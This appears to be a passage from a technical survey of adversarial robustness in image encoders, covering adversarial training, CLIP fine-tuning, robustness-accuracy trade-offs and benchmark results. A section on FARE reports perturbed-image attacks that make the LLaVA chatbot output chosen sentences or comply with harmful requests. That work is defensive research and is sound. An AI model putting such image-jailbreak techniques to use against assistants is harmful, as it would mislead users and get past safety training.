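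Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with seven steps per update takes roughly eight times as much computation. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by 8 to 25% by starting with ordinary training and switching to perturbed images later, and they report similar or better robustness. Using a single large step would save far more, but when Mądry and colleagues tried this with a budget of 8, the networks adapted to the narrow range of perturbations that one step produces and had no robustness to repeated steps. Small networks performed badly when trained against the stronger attack with repeated steps, and some gave every image the same label, although they had been accurate with ordinary training.

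The method is only as good as the attack's approximation of the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were always close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find perturbations with much higher loss. The restarts are good evidence for this but don't prove it, and a network can still fail against a stronger attack than the one used to train it.

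### Matching another image's representation

Engstrom and colleagues treat adversarial training as a way to build a human preference into a representation. People ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them too shares more invariances with people and may use more of the same features. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, mostly on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph changes each value by about 2 of 255 levels. Under attacks of this size, the ordinary network classified 4.7% of test images correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 81.9% correctly.

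They then searched for perturbations that would give a source photograph the representation of a target photograph, as Sabour and colleagues had done to build feature adversaries. At first they set no effective limit on the perturbation. In the ordinary network, the result still looked like the source, as a feature adversary does. In the adversarially trained network, the result looked like the target, whichever source they started from.

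Next they limited the length of the perturbation. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's after only a small change to the image. In the adversarially trained network, the search came close only when the limit was far larger than 3. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, some recognisable parts of the target appeared in the image. Ordinary training had not made Sabour's CaffeNet any harder to imitate, so the difference seems to come from the new objective rather than from learning the classes.

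Training only covers perturbations up to a length of 3, so resistance to longer ones needs an explanation. Part of the explanation may be that resistance to short perturbations adds up. If a perturbation of length 3 moves the representation at most a tenth of the initial distance to the target, and this is true at every image along the way, reaching the target takes a perturbation of length at least 30. But adversarial training enforces this resistance only around the training photographs, and the search passes through many other images. The resistance also doesn't explain why the final image resembles the target.

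The evidence of resemblance is less exact than the measurements of distance, because Engstrom and colleagues show example images without testing whether people can identify them. Feather and colleagues asked people to identify metamers and found that they did clearly better when the network had been adversarially trained, but still not as well as with natural photographs.

### Rebuilding, blending and editing images

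If images with matching representations look alike, a search should be able to recover an image from its representation without Mahendran and Vedaldi's natural-image penalties. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search from random noise for 10,000 gradient steps. It produced recognisable versions of the test photographs with the adversarially trained network but not with the ordinary one. The method also worked for artificial patterns and for ImageNet classes outside the nine groups used in training. The reconstructions resembled the unfamiliar objects, whereas a network that had learned only to tell its nine groups apart might have turned them into familiar ones. The representation must therefore encode shapes and colours that are not specific to the training classes.

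Engstrom and colleagues also blended two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. They took a point on the line between the two representations and searched for an image that matched it:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\|\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2) - R(x)\big\|_2$$

The pixel average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. The search for images between the two photographs started from such averages. It produced images that looked like plausible intermediate forms when it used the adversarially trained network, but with the ordinary network the results still looked much like the pixel averages.

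Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable patterns by raising a single number in the adversarially trained network's representation. For a given number, the same pattern appeared whether they started from a photograph or from noise, and the test photographs with the highest values for that number contained it too. They used no penalties, so the patterns cannot have come from assumptions about what natural images look like. For an ordinary VGG16, the results were less recognisable, even when the search added random shifts and rotations to improve the pictures.

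They could also use these numbers to edit photographs. For example, they raised one number until it was the largest in the representation, which added stripes to an animal and left the rest of the picture intact.

### Do these representations work better for new tasks?

Features that people can recognise might also be more useful for tasks the network was not trained on. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on new tasks. To find out which effect is larger, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted standard and adversarially trained networks to twelve other image collections. They either trained a linear probe on the frozen network or retrained all the weights. For each collection, they chose the best architecture and training budget using one set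 of random seeds and measured accuracy using another.

| Image collection | Frozen, standard (%) | Frozen, robust (%) | Retrained, standard (%) | Retrained, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

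With frozen weights, the robust networks scored about 5 points higher on average than ordinary ones. More than half of that gain came from the two CIFAR collections, and the average gain on the other ten was 2.7 points. Retraining all the weights almost eliminated the difference, presumably because an ordinary network can then replace features that don't suit the new task.

CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads each original pixel over about 49 new ones. The enlarged pictures contain no fine detail, so a network loses nothing by ignoring it. This is consistent with the best training budgets, which were 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for the other collections. Telling apart two models of aircraft, for example, may depend on small details that training against large perturbations teaches a network to ignore.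 When Salman and colleagues shrank all the collections to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the budget affected accuracy in much the same way for each collection.

Robustness and ImageNet accuracy each seem to improve performance on new tasks. Salman and colleagues trained robust networks of six architectures with the same budget, and ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in their accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for ordinary networks. Robust networks also did better on new tasks than networks trained on repainted ImageNet photographs, so relying less on texture probably doesn't fully explain their advantage. Salman and colleagues report that robust networks were also better at finding and outlining objects. In one of those tests, however, they compared the best of twelve robust networks with a single ordinary one, which favours the robust networks.

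Some of the robustness carries over too. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) adapted a robust ImageNet network to CIFAR. The adapted network was less robust than one trained on perturbed CIFAR images from the start, but considerably more accurate on unperturbed images. With very few training images per class, it was both more robust and more accurate.

### Holding CLIP's representation in place

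Running a many-step attack throughout CLIP's original training would multiply an already large amount of computation, so researchers train the finished encoder a little further on perturbed images. The first such method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with the text vectors of their class names. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with it. Training on ImageNet's class names can distort the representation of everything else. TeCoA also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, while chatbots that use CLIP as their encoder receive the vectors with their original lengths.

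Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. It takes the original encoder $R_0$ as a fixed reference and trains a copy $R$ to give perturbed images the vectors that $R_0$ gave the unperturbed ones:

$$\min_R \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|R(z) - R_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The unperturbed image is one of the allowed values of $z$, so the objective also keeps the vectors of ordinary photographs near their original positions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this limits how much CLIP's matching of images with text can change. If an image's vector moves by a distance $m$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2m$ divided by the length of the original vector. For example, if a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

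The training used ten attack steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute for CLIP's original training. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy on 13 collections other than ImageNet, and budgets are in brightness levels.

| Encoder | No attack (%) | Budget of 2 (%) | Budget of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
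| FARE, trained with a budget of 2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 4 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At both training budgets, FARE kept about 7 points more accuracy on unperturbed images than TeCoA. The two were mostly similar in robustness, but TeCoA did clearly better when both were trained with a budget of 2 and attacked with a budget of 4. TeCoA also did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training.

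Because its vectors stay close to CLIP's, a FARE encoder can replace CLIP inside a finished chatbot. Schlarmann and colleagues put one into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. They then altered images to make the chatbot output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They tested six sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. With the original CLIP, all 150 attacks succeeded at a budget of 2 levels. With the FARE encoder trained at 4 levels, none succeeded at a budget of 2 or 4.

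FARE had a smaller benefit against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was unperturbed and 36 when it was perturbed with a budget of 64 levels. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 23. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the protection.

FARE preserves CLIP's representation only for images like those in its training data. Accuracy on unattacked satellite photographs fell from 62.6% for CLIP to 18.3% for FARE trained against perturbations of up to 4 levels. ImageNet, the training set, contains few such photographs, so training did little to preserve their vectors. These vectors may also depend on fine texture that adversarial training suppresses.

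The objective also copies CLIP's faults. If the original encoder gives nearly the same vector to a dog facing left and a dog facing right, FARE trains the new encoder to do the same. FARE makes CLIP's existing arrangement of images more stable, whereas Engstrom and colleagues trained a network from scratch and got a different arrangement. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back to guide the fine-tuning, to try to improve zero-shot robustness further.

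### Are robust networks closer to a monkey's visual cortex?

Engstrom's experiments suggest that adversarial training makes a representation more like human vision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested a related idea in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* by comparing networks with neural recordings from two macaques. The monkeys viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, such as animals, cars and fruit. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex that help recognise objects.

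Their measure compares which images two observers find easy or hard. To compare them on cats and dogs, for example, the method finds the direction in each observer's representation, whether a monkey's or a network's, that best separates the two categories. An image's position along that direction measures how cat-like or dog-like it is for that observer. The method then takes all the images of one category and correlates their positions for the two observers. Two observers can both be right 90% of the time and still have a low correlation if different cats look most dog-like to each of them.

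Recordings from neurons are noisy, which lowers any correlation. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the average correlation between halves of different observers' data, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between the two halves of each observer's own data. If $r_A$ is 0.5 for a monkey and $r_B$ is 0.9 for a network, an $r_{\text{between}}$ of 0.3 becomes a corrected correlation of 0.45.

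| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks of different architectures agree closely with one another, but it did not bring them closer to the monkeys. Their average agreement with the monkeys was 0.02 lower than that of the standard networks. This difference is smaller than the spread among the standard networks (a standard deviation of 0.05), so it is weak evidence that adversarial training makes a network less like a monkey's cortex, but it is much better evidence that there was no improvement. Among the standard networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy agreed more with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Adversarially trained networks tend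 to be less accurate, so on that trend they should have scored higher.

Two monkeys are a small sample, and their agreement was only 0.41 when Qian and colleagues used IT alone. The researchers also caution against generalising to people, because the objects may not matter to monkeys as they do to humans. The result doesn't contradict Engstrom's experiments, because those used images constructed by a search, while the monkeys saw ordinary pictures of objects. Adversarial training may remove a network's responses to patterns that no person would notice, yet leave idiosyncrasies in which cats it represents as similar to dogs.

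### Can the geometry of a representation reveal robustness?

Accuracy under attack shows only whether the attack changed the predicted label. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) asked whether measuring how the representation moves would lead to a different assessment of robustness. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training, and each of the other 45 was trained against one of three single-step attacks, with one of five limits on perturbation size.

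All three attacks follow the gradient but scale it differently. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget. The second attack sets the Euclidean length of the whole change. The third gives the full budget only to the pixel with the largest gradient and changes every other pixel by less. The main geometric measure was the average distance that an attack moved an image's representation, divided by the typical distance between two unperturbed images:

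$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_i\,\|h_i - h_i^{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\text{median}_{i,j}\,\|h_i - h_j\|_2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $h_i^{\text{adv}}$ is that of its perturbed version. Another measure was how often the original image was still among the ten nearest neighbours of its perturbed version.

The networks trained on the third attack lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained against. But they ranked worst among the adversarially trained networks on geometry, averaged over all three attacks. At the largest perturbation budget, their representations moved by 0.233 on average, and only 30% of the perturbed images still had their original among the ten nearest neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite ways on accuracy and geometry.

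Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of attack. At the largest budget, the third attack changed an image by an average Euclidean length of only 0.64, against 2.63 for the fast gradient sign method, so the networks trained on it had a much easier test. When all the networks were tested on the same attack, with budgets of 8 levels or more, those trained on the third attack also came last in accuracy among the adversarially trained networks. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty and recommend geometry as a fairer comparison, but testing accuracy under a shared attack solves the same problem.

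Measuring how far the representations moved did add some information to the accuracy results. Under the strongest fast gradient sign attack, an ordinary network lost 85.6 points of accuracy and its representations moved by 0.414. A network trained on the third attack lost 72.1 points and its representations moved by 0.300, while one trained on the fast gradient sign method lost 32.6 points and its representations moved by 0.206. Training on the third attack therefore gave about a quarter of the other method's benefit in accuracy but more than half of its benefit in distance. It made the representations move less, but not by enough to keep most images in the correct class.

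The measurements also depend on whether one uses the full representation or a summary of it. The main results use a three-dimensional summary of the 64 numbers in the last layer before the output. For an ordinary network under a fast gradient sign attack of 16 levels, 25% of perturbed images still had their original among the ten nearest neighbours in the summary, but 87% did in the full 64 dimensions. Because the results can differ this much, the diagnostic needs testing on larger networks and photographs before anyone relies on it. It also needs testing with stronger attacks, since all of these took a single step and were designed to change the label. Searching for perturbations that change the representation itself, as Sabour did, would test its stability more directly.

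## Does a representation that recognises more accurately also resist perturbations better?

Adversarially trained networks usually recognise ordinary photographs less accurately than networks with standard training. CLIP, for example, became less accurate on such photographs after FARE made it more robust. Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy or does so only with current training methods.

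### A task in which no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which the loss is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually agrees with the label, and $d$ weak features lean only slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

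Let $p$ be 95%, and let there be 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when chance moves it by more than three standard deviations, so predicting the label from that sign is about 99.9% accurate.

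An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the right answer only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

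$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p$ is 95%, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs in which the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. Without an attack, these make up about 5% of inputs, and a nearly perfect classifier has to follow the weak features on them. Once an attacker has reversed the weak features, about 95% of inputs contain this contradiction, and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. Following the strong feature instead gains 19 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses without one. The theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of the data,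 so this loss is separate from robustness's need for extra training examples.

Tsipras and colleagues also compared standard and adversarial training on real images. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, presumably because the perturbed images acted as extra training data. It lowered standard accuracy when the full training sets were used.

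### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image collections don't resemble this task. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to brightness levels out of 255. For house numbers, it leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. They also found a few similar cases in ImageNet.

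| Images | Usual budget | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| Street-view house numbers | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Part of ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

In every collection, the classes are more than two budgets apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier then exists, which assigns each image to the nearest class:

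$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\; \text{dist}\big(x,\, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of class $i$. If the classes of CIFAR-10 are 54 levels apart, a photograph changed by up to 8 levels stays within 8 levels of its own class and at least 46 levels from any other.

This is limited evidence about practical classifiers. Two different photographs will almost always differ by at least 50 levels at some pixel, so the large distances are unsurprising. The classifier also needs every possible image of each class, which nobody has. With only the training images, it just finds the nearest one, which is usually far away in a space with so many dimensions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't rule out closer pairs among images outside the collections.

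### Why both arguments can be right

In the artificial task, any combination of feature values can occur with either label, so the classes overlap and Yang's theorem doesn't apply. The attack also changes which label the features support. After a typical attack on the 10,000 weak features, someone who knew the exact distribution would consider the wrong label about three million times as likely as the right one, even if the strong feature was still correct. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attack doesn't produce adversarial examples under its definition.

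A change of 8 levels rarely makes a photograph of a cat look like a dog, so an accurate and robust classifier probably exists for most photographs. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a network may still fail to find it. Networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns even when better evidence is available, and they will lose that accuracy if training stops them from using those patterns. If so, the theorem describes the features a network has learned, while Yang's result describes the images.

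Yang and colleagues found signs that the difficulty lies in learning. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under a ten-step attack, the figures were about 93% and 44%. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

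Dropout raised both accuracies, so the network without it had not reached any fundamental limit. But dropout also reduced accuracy under attack on the training images from about 88% to 70%. The gap between training and test images narrowed mostly because of this drop, so poor generalisation can't be the only obstacle.

### The best robust networks

The public leaderboard RobustBench compares robust networks using AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four leading ImageNet networks. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* and the most robust of the four ImageNet networks.

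| Images | Robust network | Budget (of 255 levels) | No attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best ordinary network, no attack (%) | Robust figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 8 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | Bunzel, July 2026 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 4 | 79.7 | 62.3 | 91.0 | Reznik and colleagues, 2026 |

The ImageNet figures for Swin-L come from a random sample of 1,000 photographs, so the robust accuracy could be off by about three points in either direction. The two rows also use different budgets, so they don't show which collection is harder to defend.

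Robust networks are less accurate than the best ordinary networks partly because their architectures differ. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. No robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points. The ImageNet comparison may understate the gap, because Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

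Among adversarially trained networks, however, the more accurate ones also tend to be more robust. Reznik and colleagues describe four networks, all trained with a budget of 4 levels. As standard accuracy rises from 71.0% to 74.7%, 78.8% and 79.7%, robust accuracy rises from 42.2% to 49.7%, 60.1% and 62.3%. Better architectures and longer training can therefore improve both kinds of accuracy. The trade-off appears when researchers switch the same architecture from ordinary to adversarial training.

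Higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network sorts images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of these networks confidently classified differently, for example as a lion and a garbage truck. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagreed and only one could match a person's choice.

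The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to make robust networks disagree with one another, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Can more computation close the gap?

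Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For training images of ideal quality, it is

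$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the predicted losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

The formula also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, was about one point more robust. Trained with more computation, the paper's best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record of 71.07%.

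They estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods and architectures don't improve.

The human level in this estimate comes from three members of the research team, who classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but it doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool the network. The participants also misclassified some of the unperturbed originals, so the perturbations didn't cause all their errors.

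Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In some of them, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for humans was 96.46%.

The invalid images also weaken Yang's argument. The original photographs in CIFAR-10 are far apart, but some have a neighbour within 8 levels that people would put in a different class. A classifier that keeps the original label for every change of that size is robust by the usual definition, but it disagrees with people about what the changed picture shows, so 100% robust accuracy would be the wrong goal for those images.

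Progress since 2024 has been slow. The leading CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, is only 1.57 points above Bartoldson's, and even that gain may not be real. The leading network uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network's features after training. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, adding MeanSparse to a robust network raised its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78%. A different attack then reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the lowest accuracy known for the unmodified network, 42.66%. The improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore came from making AutoAttack less effective. Because defences can have this effect, *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit attacks adapted to particular defences.

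### Everyday changes

Robust accuracy measures how often a model is still correct after the worst change that an attack can find within a set size limit. Compression and blur often change an image much more, but nobody chooses those changes to cause a particular error.

In their April 2026 study of nine everyday changes to images, Liu and colleagues measured classification accuracy as well as how far the representations moved. They classified the images using CLIP without labelled training images, and using a linear probe on the largest DINOv2. The table gives average accuracy over different strengths of each change.

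| Change | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | DINOv2, ImageNet (%) | CLIP, food photographs (%) | DINOv2, food photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |

Both encoders lost some accuracy under every change, but neither came close to failing completely. DINOv2 was more accurate to begin with and lost less in most cases. Out-of-focus blur lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.3 for CLIP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoders, because the DINOv2 classifier had learned from labelled photographs and CLIP's had not.

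Larger encoders didn't consistently resist perturbations better. The representations of the largest DINOv2 model moved less than those of the next largest under all nine perturbations, but those of larger CLIP models generally moved more. Architecture had a clearer effect. Among CLIP models of similar size, the representations of vision transformers moved less than those of ResNets under every perturbation.

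Liu and colleagues also made CLIP's representations more stable with hardly any change in accuracy on unperturbed images, which adversarial training usually reduces. They trained it further on 20,000 photographs to produce similar representations for an image and its compressed copy, while penalising changes from the original encoder's representations.

Among newer encoders, too, higher ImageNet accuracy sometimes comes with better resistance to everyday changes, but not always. In the DINOv3 team's own tests, DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 on both ImageNet and corrupted images, but SigLIP 2, which was more accurate than either on ImageNet, did worst on corrupted images.

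### Attacks on the tasks built on an encoder

Many systems use the same frozen encoder, so a weakness in it can affect all of them. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (May 2026) tested a small DINOv2 on four tasks with a budget of only 3 levels. They also tested PaliGemma, which answers questions about images and uses SigLIP as its encoder.

They used three attacks of 50 steps each: ordinary projected gradient descent, a momentum attack and a transformation attack. The momentum attack adds part of the direction from earlier steps to each new step. The transformation attack averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, so that its perturbation is more likely to survive image processing. The table gives the results without any defence.

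| Model and task | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Momentum attack | Transformation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DINOv2, segmentation score (%) | 79.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| DINOv2, depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 | 6.28 | 4.11 |
| DINOv2, finding the same landmark (mean average precision, %) | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
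| PaliGemma, yes-or-no questions (%) | 95.9 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 71.0 |
| PaliGemma, questions about numbers (%) | 72.7 | 50.3 | 48.8 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma, other questions (%) | 77.1 | 51.8 | 50.3 | 32.7 |

PaliGemma's higher scores don't show that it is more robust than DINOv2, because the two models were attacked differently. The attacks on DINOv2 directly increased its error on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The attacks on PaliGemma only changed the output of its image encoder, without using the question or the answer. Attacking the answers directly would probably do more damage. Even so, the transformation attack more than halved PaliGemma's accuracy on questions about numbers and on those in the "other" category.

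DINOv2's results also show that robustness to everyday perturbations is a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Blurring the photographs reduced its classification accuracy only from 94.9% to 90.8%, although the blur was much easier to see than a change of 3 levels. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to zero, but blurring the altered images raised it to 88.6%. The attack therefore seems to depend on fine detail that the encoder doesn't need for most photographs.

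Belousov and colleagues use this as a defence. They add dithering, which reduces each colour to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels per colour and then a blur, DINOv2 kept 79.6% accuracy under the transformation attack, compared with 69.7% with blur alone. They report that dithering also helps against an attacker who expects it. But dithering has no usable gradient, so their attacker had to approximate one, and a better approximation might weaken the defence. MeanSparse also looked effective on CIFAR-100 until it was tested against a different attack.

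Better recognition alone has not made these encoders resistant to attack. DINOv2 classified nearly 95% of the photographs correctly, but changes of at most 3 levels made almost all of those answers wrong. In the tests of FARE, changes of at most 2 levels reduced CLIP's average accuracy to zero. The ImageNet networks that still classify about 60% of photographs correctly under attacks of 4 levels all had adversarial training, and they recognise unperturbed photographs less accurately than the best ordinary networks.
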